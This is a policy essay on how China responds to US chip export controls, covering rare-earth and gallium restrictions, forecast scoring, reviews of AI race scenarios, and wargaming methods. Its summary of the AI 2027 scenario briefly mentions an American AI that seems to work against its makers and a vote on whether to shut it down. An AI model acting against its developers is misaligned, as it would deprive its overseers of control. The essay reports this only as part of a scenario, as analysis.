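An explanation based on what China stands to lose works less well for rare earths. The April 2025 licences cut into Chinese exporters' sales everywhere and gave other countries a reason to build their own refineries. China's restraint in November 2026 is just as hard to explain this way, because renewing the gallium ban would have cost exporters very little after their sales of the raw metal collapsed. Renewal would have done more harm to the truce, so the explanation has to include diplomatic losses as well as trade losses.

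### Legal instruments

China can retaliate faster when it already has the legal powers, as it did for the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 package. But a lack of legal powers does not explain its restraint well. The Export Control Law had been in force for almost two years when the United States announced its first chip controls, yet China did not use it on any mineral until 2023. In November 2026, the ban would have resumed automatically, and China had also added to its legal powers that year. A forecaster can check in advance whether China has the powers to retaliate quickly, but China has often left such powers unused.

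### Summits and the truce

The most common explanation for China's restraint in November is that it wanted to protect its trade truce with the United States. A summit in September had extended the truce by two months and produced agreements to discuss the $30 billion of tariff cuts and on coal imports, along with plans for communication on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Xi is also likely to seek a fourth term at the 2027 party congress, which The Straits Times suggests gives him a reason to keep relations with Washington stable.

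Conditions were similar in late 2022, when China did not impose counter-controls in response to the first US chip controls. A party congress opened shortly after Washington announced the chip controls, and the US secretary of state was planning a visit.

Other cases count against this explanation. The June 2026 listings came a month after Trump visited Beijing, and the August measures came six days after the trade negotiators' call. Both came during the truce and the run-up to the 2027 congress. China announced its October 2025 package three weeks before the two presidents met in Busan, where it agreed to suspend those rules in return for American concessions. A coming summit may therefore encourage a government to build up leverage.

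A narrower version fits 2026 better. Since November 2025 China has retaliated with new, limited measures but has not revived the controls it suspended under the truce. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, which implies much the same. But this version is based on the few cases it explains, so only new cases can test it.

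China may also have doubted that the rule was settled American policy. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Trump's support for Huang gave China some reason to expect lenient enforcement. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s China policy satisfies neither hawks nor doves* (2026) describes the same division, in which Trump embraces Xi while his government chokes off Chinese companies. Such divisions do not always persuade China to wait, however. In August it did not wait for Trump to overrule the FCC.

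### Keeping the threat in reserve

A government can sometimes gain more by making a threat than by carrying it out. Once China cuts off a mineral, buyers look for other suppliers, which weakens the next threat. Suspending a ban for two months at a time regularly reminds Washington that the ban could return. Zhao called this a "re-escalation switch" that Beijing could use if the next American chip measure went further.

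The dates support his view. China has suspended its broader rare-earth controls until 10 January, the day the truce ends, and its gallium ban until 27 January. By then China will know whether Washington has renewed the truce, and the comment period on the remote-access rule will have closed. It will not yet know how BIS treats existing data centres, whose deadline is in February, but another short extension would cover that deadline.

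This explanation fits almost any period of calm, so it is useful only if it also specifies what would end the calm. But "further" could mean a new rule, strict enforcement of the present one or a large tariff. The threat also failed to deter the remote-access rule, which Washington announced twelve days before the mineral suspension was due to end. If China keeps holding back after such measures, American officials may stop believing the threat, which would eventually give China a reason to carry it out.

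### Limits of the comparison

The episodes are too few to tell these explanations apart. The table has fifteen rows, and some share a cause. The Micron review and the gallium licences may both have been late responses to the October 2022 controls. With five explanations, some combination will fit so few cases by chance.

The choice of cases also matters. The table omits the antimony licences of September 2024, which had no obvious American trigger, and a set of mineral restrictions in February 2025 that were part of the tariff war. It also omits hundreds of additions to the American Entity List. The United States added more than 400 Chinese companies to the list in 2023 and 2024, while China announced only a handful of export controls, so most of those additions cannot have prompted a counter-control of their own.

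Even when China announces no retaliation, it may be slowing deliveries. On 20 November the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said China had to ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington would consider extending the truce, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). The remote-access rule had been in force for one day, so it cannot have caused the shortfall. But China can vary the supply through licensing without announcing anything, just as it slowed mergers after October 2022.

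Nearly all the cases involve the same two governments, and most of the recent ones involve the same two presidents. China's treatment of Japan suggests that other disputes work differently. In January 2026, China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users after Japan's leader made remarks about Taiwan, according to a bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau. Japan had imposed no new technology control that could have prompted the ban. A model based only on American chip rules would not have predicted the ban, and may be just as unreliable for the Netherlands or South Korea.

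### Always predicting retaliation

The table includes seven occasions when Washington tightened its technology controls: October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, May 2025, September 2025, June 2026 and November 2026. China took a countermeasure within two weeks on four of them, counting the uncertain case of May 2025. This record does not support expecting retaliation every time, as a forecaster might have decided to do after 2025.

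The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. For *n* events it is

B = (1/n) · Σ (p − o)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast each time | If China retaliated in 4 of 7 cases | If May 2025 does not count (3 of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to retaliate | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 50% chance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
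| Certain not to retaliate | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Always predicting retaliation does worse than giving retaliation a 50% chance every time. Whether that rule does better than always predicting no retaliation depends on how one doubtful case is classified. Seven events are too few to estimate the true rate of retaliation, but they are enough to show that neither rule is reliable.

A longer deadline would make this forecast more likely to come true. China restricted gallium nine months after the October 2022 controls, and it could still retaliate for the remote-access rule in 2027. A forecast with no deadline could hardly be wrong, but it would be little help to an official deciding whether to stockpile magnets this winter.

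The forecaster would also have to predict the size of the retaliation. China did retaliate in June and August 2026, but someone who expected another rare-earth cut-off would have greatly overestimated the damage. A government that expects a cut-off after every new rule may give up controls it could have kept.

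## What AI scenarios of 2025 and 2026 assume about China's response

Anyone who writes a scenario of the US-China contest over AI has to decide how much compute China will have, and therefore what the chip controls will achieve. In the best-known scenarios of 2025 and 2026, China smuggles chips, makes its own, pools them in one project, copies or steals American models, and considers attacking Taiwan. These scenarios mostly leave out two other responses: restricting exports that America needs, and turning down American chips that Washington is willing to sell.

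### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass humans at everything. It came out on 3 April 2025, the day before China began licensing exports of seven rare earths. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In October 2027 the story splits into one ending in which the Americans race on and another in which they slow down.

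By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. It has doubled its stock in a year, from 1.5 million to 3 million H100-equivalents, using chips from three sources:

| Source | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend 910C | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Weaker chips imported legally, such as the H20 | About 1 million | 250,000 |

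In AI 2027, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together under DeepCent and sends more than 80% of new chips to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's best model. The US government retaliates with cyberattacks, and both sides move forces around Taiwan.

The theft helps keep DeepCent only two months behind by the autumn, and that narrow gap becomes the main argument against shutting down an American AI that seems to be working against its makers. Under this pressure from China, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the AI in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

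Washington tightens its chip controls in August 2027 and, in the slowdown ending, again in December, and it never loosens them. China seeks an arms control treaty in August, and in the race ending it later offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the Americans refuse. Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, but China never attacks. Neither ending includes a Chinese export restriction. China wins no American concession until superintelligent AIs negotiate a treaty, in 2028 or 2029.

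In the scenario, China also buys the chips it can get legally, but in reality Beijing had banned the H20 by the end of 2025. This mistake made little difference to the forecast. Without legal imports, China's projected compute in mid-2026 would have been 2.75 million H100-equivalents instead of 3 million, or about 11% of the world's total instead of 12%.

### The compute forecast and "Why America Wins"

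Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, explains the numbers. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. He multiplied yearly improvements in the chips by yearly growth in their production:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2 times a year.

He considered three limits on production: wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. He thought packaging and memory would hold production back, and he did not discuss raw materials.

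Dean kept China's share of world compute at about 13% because he assumed that Washington would keep enforcing its controls poorly. In his scenario, China devotes 90% of its chips to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, which gives a single national project about 12% of the world's compute (0.9 × 13%). In 2024, the whole country devoted only 2–3% of world compute to that purpose.

*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online forum post, objected that the production forecast "basically completely ignores China". This is a fair criticism of the method, since Dean mainly modelled TSMC and SK Hynix and assumed the rest of the market would follow similar trends. But the resulting figure for Huawei was reasonable. The scenario's 800,000 H100-equivalents for the year to mid-2026 are slightly fewer than the 880,000 Epoch AI estimates for all of 2026.

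The pooling of chips is harder to check. In the story, 40% of China's AI compute is at one site by February 2027. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate does not support the story's schedule, but it covers only one company's site and does not rule out a larger one elsewhere or a project spread over several sites.

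The same group defended its view of China in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. It put America's share of advanced AI chips at about 75% in 2024 and China's at 15%, and expected little change through 2027. China would gather 10 of its 15 percentage points in one national project, while the leading American project would have 15–20% of the world total. The American project's lead is then

lead = u / (k · s),

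where *u* is its share of world compute, *s* is China's share and *k* is the fraction that China pools. With *k* at 10/15 and *s* at 15%, the lead is between 1.5 and 2 times.

A lead that small could be sensitive to a second-round response, in which Washington allows more chip sales under Chinese pressure. China's share would have to rise to between 22.5% and 30% to erase the lead. Dean expected a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so China would need at least 9 million, 3 million more than its 15% share. The American rule of January 2026 allowed sales of at most about a million H200s, each with the processing power of one H100. Even if Beijing had let them all in, the American project would have kept a lead, though a concession several times larger could have eliminated it.

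In their policy advice, the authors wrote that they could think of nothing more important for readers who care about the race with China than enforcing the chip controls. They estimated that a few hundred million dollars would be enough to win the race decisively. That figure covers the American enforcement budget but, like Rhodium Group's 2022 estimates of lost equipment sales, does not account for what China might do in return.

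They expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it became strict. They treated stricter controls only as a delay and did not consider whether the controls might also make Chinese companies try harder. They accepted that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI came in the 2030s.

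### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The American AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, published *2028* in May 2026. The paper compares two futures that differ mainly in what Washington does. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying its models, and by 2028 American AI is 12–24 months ahead. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and China is only a few months behind.

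In both futures, Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic also considered self-supply, the possibility that the controls would speed up China's own chip industry. It found little evidence that Chinese production would challenge the American lead, partly because Beijing's largest programmes began before the controls. It cited a forecast that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia in 2027.

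Neither future includes a Chinese counter-control. In the first, the growing American lead gives Washington more leverage over Beijing, including on trade. In 2025, however, China's rare-earth restrictions gave Beijing leverage over American technology policy even though the United States was well ahead in AI.

In the second future, China meets its own needs partly with licensed American chips, so it can export older Chinese ones. This assumes that Beijing will let the American chips in. That was uncertain in May 2026, and by November Beijing was still keeping out most of the H200s shipped for Chinese customers.

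Anthropic recommended that Washington stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips in foreign data centres. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but by May the Senate had not. The remote-access rule of November 2026 imposed much of this restriction. China did not retaliate in the first two weeks, so this partial test has not yet shown that the forecast was wrong to leave out retaliation.

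### China as an active opponent

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, criticised analysts who treat China as "a static and predictable foil". Harithas estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million (4.8 million elsewhere in the paper). He argued that these totals mattered less than whether China could gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. He thought China could match the largest American training clusters for a time, but would struggle if a leading model needed millions of chips by 2030.

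Harithas then looked at the contest as a Chinese planner might. He expected Beijing to reorganise its technology bureaucracy, pool its chips and look for technical routes around the controls, such as new light sources for lithography and AI methods that need less compute. He also expected it to hide its progress, perhaps by putting a large data centre among aluminium smelters to disguise the centre's power use, or by announcing modest targets to avoid alarming Washington.

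China can do all of this with its own resources, and none of it pressures the United States to change its policy. The CSIS paper therefore covers self-supply thoroughly but contains no counter-control. It also assumes that China will keep buying foreign chips. Including deliveries expected in 2025, nearly 2.7 million of China's 4.6 million chips were versions that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

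*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts a much more forceful response. It argues that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly degrade a training run, launch cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers. It also recommends that the United States make advanced chips at home because of the risks to Taiwan.

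Hendrycks and colleagues discuss responses to an attempt to build a dominant AI, so they say little about how China would answer a new rule on chip exports. Their argument is still relevant to what happens if the controls succeed. Anthropic treats a large American lead as a deterrent to aggression, while Hendrycks and colleagues think a state may strike early if it fears a rival will soon overpower it. They point out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. If they are right, controls that widen the lead could make an attack more likely, and Anthropic's first scenario would be less stable than it looks.

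### Taiwan, trade and longer timelines

Some other scenarios give China's response, or a wider conflict, more influence on the outcome. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China is 15 years behind in lithography but tries much harder to build its own machines once it sees that it is losing. The longer timeline gives domestic production time to affect the outcome. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, the destruction of TSMC leaves both the United States and China short of chips. Each starts building an enormous new factory, but neither can finish within four years, so compute is limited for everyone.

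Readers of *AI 2027* also pointed out omissions. A reader of the follow-up essay was surprised by the absence of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025 or 2026. In a discussion of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, one contributor wanted a new compute forecast in which America loses its Taiwanese supply. The discussion also covered the possibility that a war would halt trade between the United States and China and slow AI in both. Of these objections, this last one comes closest to a counter-control, but the trade stops because of a war, not because China chooses to withhold something.

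A scenario about European AI policy comes closer to depicting the kind of bargaining that China did with rare earths. In its *Compute Forecast*, Europe uses its position in the supply chain to obtain more American chips. The forecast also assumes that China is separating its computing from Western technology, so China's share of world compute falls by only about 1.5 percentage points when more American chips go to Europe.

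The table compares the four texts that deal most directly with chip controls.

| Text | Self-supply and evasion | Counter-controls | Refusing American chips | Does China's response bring a US concession? | Effect of China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Included, with pooling and theft | Absent | Absent | Not before the final treaty | Keeps China close and pushes America to race |
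| AI Futures Project | Included; own chips judged too slow | Absent | Absent | No | Cuts the American project's lead to 1.5–2 times |
| Anthropic | Included; own chips judged weak | Absent | Absent | No; any loosening is Washington's own choice | Keeps China close if Washington does not act |
| CSIS | Main subject | Absent | Absent | No | May let one Chinese laboratory keep up for some years |

### The case for leaving retaliation out

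A possible defense of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is that a scenario has to leave things out. The introduction to the web edition calls the story "one of many possible futures" and invites readers to write others. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group also did not assume that China would simply accept defeat. In its summary, AI Futures Project concludes that the race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender.

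This is a good defence of a story meant to show how events might fit together. It is weaker here because the authors also said that their goal was predictive accuracy. They wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next, a method that tends to drop any event with less than an even chance, even if the event has several opportunities to occur. If China answers three in seven American technology controls within two weeks, roughly its record since 2022, "no retaliation" is the better guess each time. Yet in the slowdown ending Washington tightens its controls twice, and the chance of at least one countermeasure would be

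1 − (4/7)² ≈ 67%.

The calculation treats the two occasions as independent and relies on a very short record. Most of the actual countermeasures were small, so a scenario could leave out many of them without harm.

A second defence, that mineral restrictions are too slow or too weak to matter over two years, is mostly right about their direct effect on AI. But such restrictions can work quickly through politics. The magnet shortage of 2025 helped to bring American concessions within months.

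Whether retaliation could work quickly enough depends on when the controls are imposed. In *AI 2027*, Washington tightens its controls in August 2027, and in the scenario's "race" ending, AI far surpasses humans by December. Even if China won a concession in October, it would have little time to receive and install the chips. An American president who believed that the race would decide the future might also refuse to trade chips for magnets, just as the president in the scenario refuses China's other offers. Leaving out retaliation is reasonable for those months but harder to justify for 2025 and 2026, when both governments had time to bargain.

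The omission of Chinese rare-earth export controls from AI 2027 matters again in 2028. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain buys car factories and converts them to make robots, with output due to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. Robots need many small, powerful motors, which usually contain rare-earth magnets. Suppose that each robot needed 2 kilograms of magnets, about 30% of it neodymium and praseodymium. Three months' production at that rate would take 1,800 tonnes of those two metals, nearly twice what MP Materials produced in its record first quarter of 2026. Restricting exports would be an obvious way for China to slow the American build-up without going to war. AI 2027 does suggest that AI might find cheaper ways to extract materials from ore, which could solve the shortage, but it never has China restrict the supply.

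Policy papers have a different justification for holding China's behaviour constant. They argue for a choice, and this assumption isolates the effect of American decisions. It works if China would respond in the same way whatever Washington did. For chip controls, China probably would not, since tighter rules may provoke retaliation and looser ones may lead Beijing to keep the chips out.

Both responses would make Anthropic's two futures more alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that America would lead by 18 months under tight controls and by 3 months under loose ones. If there were a 30% chance that retaliation would make Washington give up the tight controls, the expected lead under them would be

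0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 3 = 13.5 months.

If there were also a 50% chance that Beijing would refuse licensed chips, and the lead would then be 6 months, the expected lead under loose controls would be

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 months.

The benefit of tight controls falls from 15 months to 9, but they still produce the larger lead. The defence is therefore enough for a paper that claims only that tight controls produce a larger lead, but not for one that recommends the policy as a whole, because a government also has to weigh the extra nine months against damage to car plants and other industries that depend on Chinese supplies.

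## How to put retaliation and escalation into a set of scenarios

Assuming that China will always retaliate is about as unreliable as assuming that it never will. An official deciding on the next export control therefore needs a scenario set, meaning several worked-out futures used together to test a policy, in which China retaliates in some futures and holds back in others. A few should also contain escalation, in which each side answers the other's measure with a stronger or broader one. Such a set takes seven steps to build:

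1. List what each side can cut off.
2. Estimate the damage from each cut-off and the time needed to find substitutes.
3. State what would trigger each response.
4. Branch on the rival's response.
5. Branch again on the second-round response, which is what the first state does next.
6. Merge the branches that lead to the same decision.
7. Name early signs for each branch that remains.

The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips is a useful test case for this, because nobody yet knows how China will respond.

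### What each side can cut off, and for how long

The list has to cover the whole economy, since the magnet shortage in 2025 affected car plants. It should also go beyond raw materials. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* points out that China dominates the manufacture of intermediate goods such as silicon wafers and permanent magnets, so a country that builds its own refinery may still need a Chinese factory for the next stage. The list should also include refusals to buy, since China has turned away American chips, and informal measures such as slow licensing.

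Officials and executives often lack this information. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAND exercise in which people from the US government and from industries that use chips responded to a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. The players were surprised by how much their industries depended on one another, and the government teams' first reaction was to ask for more analysis. Players also underestimated how long it takes to replace a supplier. RAND estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to make up for the loss of Taiwan's chip production, even on optimistic assumptions. It is better to collect such estimates before imagining how a crisis would unfold.

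A simple formula shows which of them matter most. Let *d* be the monthly loss once supplies run out, *R* the number of months the restriction lasts, *T* the months needed to find a substitute and *S* the months that existing stocks will cover. The total loss is

loss = d · max(0, min(R, T) − S).

A carmaker with one month's stock of magnets loses two months of production in a three-month restriction, whether a new magnet plant would take two years to build or five. Stocks matter most when a restriction is short, and the speed of building matters once it is long. (The formula assumes that supply stops completely, although in practice some material usually gets through.)

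The side that restricts exports also loses sales, and it may lose them for good if customers have time to switch. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* treats this as a game in which China chooses whether to restrict exports and the rest of the world chooses whether to invest in its own supply. The paper argues that China may favour only temporary restrictions. It was published on 7 October 2025. Two days later China announced its broadest rare-earth rules, which it suspended the following month. The suspension fits the argument, although China received American concessions in return.

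### Triggers, branches and early signs

A trigger should be an event that an outsider can date. "Rising tension" is too vague. For the remote-access rule, one possible trigger is the 17 February 2027 licensing deadline passing with the rule unchanged. Another is the trade truce lapsing on 10 January.

The size of a response is harder to tie to a trigger, but Combs (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission, offers a rule of thumb. China matched the April 2025 tariffs exactly. Because China sells more to the United States than it buys, equal tariffs hurt China more, so it added controls on seven rare earths to make up the difference. A forecaster can look for measures that would close such a gap in damage. With chip controls, the gap is wide from the start because China has no better chips of its own to withhold, so an equally damaging response would have to come from another industry.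 The rule of thumb is less useful for timing, and does not explain why China did no more than threaten countermeasures in the two weeks after the remote-access rule.

The branches for the rival's response must not overlap, or their probabilities will not add up to one. Governments often do several things at once, such as funding chipmakers while restricting minerals, so it helps to sort each case by its strongest measure. For most chip controls, four branches, each with a deadline, are enough to begin with: restraint, self-supply alone, refusing to buy American chips, and a counter-control. Splitting the counter-control branch by size may be worthwhile, because the export ban on ten American firms in June 2026 did far less damage than the rare-earth licences of April 2025.

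After the other state retaliates, the first state can keep, relax or tighten its policy, and the set should include all three scenarios. In May 2025 the United States responded to the shortage of rare earths with new restrictions on chip design software, which it later withdrew. Escalation is a path on which both sides keep choosing the stronger measure. If each choice had a 30% probability, three in a row would have a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. The set should still include such an unlikely path if it would end in enough damage.

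Two branches can be merged if knowing which one will happen would not change what the user of the scenarios does today, so the right merges depend on the user. A carmaker can merge all the futures in which magnets keep arriving, whatever happens to Chinese compute. An official responsible for chip controls needs to separate some of those futures, but may not care which mineral China restricts.

The user can judge which branch is becoming more likely from early signs, and customs data are among the best. Wachtmeister found that recorded Chinese gallium shipments to the United States stopped sixteen months before the official ban. The first measure can also be a sign of the next, and CSIS describes the gallium and germanium licences of July 2023 as largely a "warning shot". For the remote-access rule, a fall in magnet shipments would point towards a counter-control, as would China letting the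 suspension of its gallium ban lapse on 27 January. Another short extension of the suspension would point towards restraint. Generous licences for data centres that already serve Chinese customers would suggest that Washington was relaxing the rule before China had acted.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, a rival would have 100 units of compute without controls and 40 with them if nobody responded. An official assigns probabilities of 0.5 to restraint, 0.3 to self-supply alone, and 0.2 to a counter-control. After a counter-control, the first state is equally likely to keep its controls or relax them.

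| Rival's response | Second-round response | Probability | Rival's compute | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Controls kept | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| Self-supply alone | Controls kept | 0.3 | 55 | 45 |
| Counter-control | Controls kept | 0.1 | 55 | 45 |
| Counter-control | Controls relaxed | 0.1 | 80 | 20 |

The rival's expected compute is

0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.1 × 55 + 0.1 × 80 = 50.

The expected cut is therefore 50, compared with 60 in a fixed-response forecast. There is a 10% chance that the cut will be only 20. Restraint is still the most likely branch, so a writer who followed only the most likely event at each step would produce the fixed-response forecast.

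Two branches leave the rival with 55 units of compute. An official who cares only about compute can merge them into a single branch with a probability of 0.4, but one who is also responsible for car plants should keep them separate, because a mineral shortage occurs in only one of them.

Now suppose that the controls cost the first state as much, in lost sales and enforcement, as a cut of 45 is worth to it. The fixed-response forecast makes the policy worth 15 points and the full forecast makes it worth 5, so the official would adopt it either way. To see when that changes, let *p* be the probability of a counter-control and *q* the probability that the first state relaxes its controls after one. If restraint and self-supply share the remaining probability in the same ratio as before, the rival's expected compute is about

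(1 − p) · 45.6 + p · (55 + 25q).

The controls stop being worthwhile when this rises above 55. The table gives the value of *p* at which that happens.

| Chance that the first state relaxes its controls (*q*) | Break-even chance of a counter-control (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 27% |

A government can accept a high risk of retaliation if it is confident that it will keep its controls. If it expects to give way, it needs to be much more cautious and should perhaps choose a narrower control that it is willing to defend.

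The choice is less sensitive to self-supply. With the chance of a counter-control fixed at 20%, the chance of restraint would have to fall from 50% to about 17% before the controls stopped being worthwhile. The official should therefore spend more time on the chance of a counter-control than on whether the rival will build more factories.

So far the example leaves out the damage that a counter-control does at home. If that damage were worth 25 points, the break-even value of *p* at *q* = 50% would fall from 43% to 20%, which is the official's own estimate. The decision would then be a toss-up. (These calculations assume that the controls cost the same whether or not the first state later relaxes them.)

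Early signs can change the decision too. Suppose a slowdown in mineral shipments is three times as common before a counter-control as before any other response. Seeing the slowdown would then raise a probability of 20%, or odds of one to four, to odds of three to four, or 43%. This would bring the official to the break-even point even without counting damage at home.

### How well role-play predicts responses

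Forecasters usually get such probabilities by asking experts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested whether acting out a dispute works better. He opens with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. In 1999 the government split the rest of the state generator into three competing companies, and Contact had its executives play the new firms' managers in a simulated market. The executives behaved so differently in the role-play from what they had expected that Contact ignored the result. The role-play turned out to be right, and a Contact manager said the company learned this "to our cost".

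Green used six real conflicts and disguised most of them so that participants would not recognise them. Each role-player, usually a student, received one role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. Groups then acted out the dispute, often for up to an hour, and matched their decision to one on a list. Other participants read about the same conflicts and chose the decision they thought most likely. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, who specialise in the mathematics of strategic choice. Only 21 sent forecasts, and most of those who explained their refusal said they were too busy.

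The role-players were right in 64% of cases, the game theorists in 37% and the people using unaided judgement in 28%. Picking at random would have given 27%. Much of the game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from a case about a drug company's board, in which they scored 84%. Green later excluded that case because it involved no interaction between the board and the other party, the drug's consumers.

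Other researchers suggested that the choice of conflicts might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. The combined percentages of correct forecasts were as follows.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
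|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Syria and Iraq over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
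| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

More experienced game theorists did no better than newer ones. This surprised people who work on conflicts. Green and a colleague had asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, and the typical answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

The most common answer from each set of role-plays was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Role-playing also costs little. Green estimated that ten role-plays cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it spent writing the description of the dispute.

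*Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), a review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, also reports that role-play was more accurate than unaided expert opinion, with 56% of predictions correct against 16% across five actual situations. Green took the role-play results for four of his first six conflicts from Armstrong's work, so these are not two independent tests. Armstrong adds that role-play works best when two parties are responding to a large change, and a new chip control fits that description.

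Only one of Green's conflicts was between governments, but it resembles a technology cut-off. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Syria released more water. Nine of ten role-plays ended that way. Six of eight game theorists also predicted this outcome, so the case gives little reason to prefer either method.

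The experiments have other weaknesses as a guide to how Beijing will respond. For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was written after the outcome, so participants knew that the right answer was probably on it. A forecaster in 2022 would first have had to think of gallium restrictions as a possible Chinese response. Many of the disputes also ended in a meeting or negotiation that a small group could imitate in an hour, whereas several Chinese ministries may take months to prepare a restriction.

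Experts can also improve their forecasts by comparing a conflict with similar past ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green found that people who did this systematically were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for experts without a formal method. This is a reason to start with the record of China's earlier responses and then hold role-plays for the new case.

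### What larger games can show

Policy institutes generally run longer games with more senior players. *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes a game that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held online in April 2021 to explore how China might gain control over Taiwan's chip industry without going to war. Thirty people from government, industry and civil society formed American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams. The game began in an imagined January 2025, after corrupted code had stopped production at three TSMC factories, and ran for four moves, each representing a year. After each move, the organisers decided which actions had succeeded and told the teams, who then planned their replies.

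They also tracked five indices, including each country's chip output and the financial health of its companies. Their model of the industry included raw materials but gave most weight to Japanese photoresists. The result of a game depends on what its designers believe about who can hurt whom, so a Chinese team that tried to withhold gallium might have achieved little, however much harm it would have done in reality.

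The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a game in June 2023 that came closer to what China later did. The game started with Chinese pressure on Taiwan's trade, according to *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* (Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2023). In the first of three moves, the American team raised tariffs and widened financial sanctions. The Chinese team restricted exports of industrial inputs, including chemicals for making medicines, which surprised the American team. A month after the game, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences.

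The teams also misread one another. The Chinese team sold American financial assets, perhaps to protect itself, but the sale added to the impression that China was attacking. The team later offered Europe better trade terms while hinting that it might support Russia in Ukraine. Europe paid more attention to the hint and increased its support for Taiwan. An analyst working alone might well list both moves without anticipating how the other side would interpret them.

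MIT's economic model estimated that by the end of the third year, China had lost 11% of GDP and the United States 4%, compared with what each would otherwise have produced. After the first year, the Chinese team struggled to find new measures that would not hurt China at least as much as their target. One participant called the team's harshest option a "murder-suicide package". The real rare-earth restrictions of 2025 exerted more pressure relative to the harm they did to China. But those restrictions arose from a trade war and the game was about Taiwan, so the comparison does not show that the players chose badly.

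A third study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), has the advantage of drawing on 43 sessions of the same game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the game, Intelligence Rising, players representing governments and technology companies compete to develop very powerful AI. In these sessions, disruptions to the chip supply chain usually slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Losing sides often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its AI. Government policy tended to be slow and reactive.

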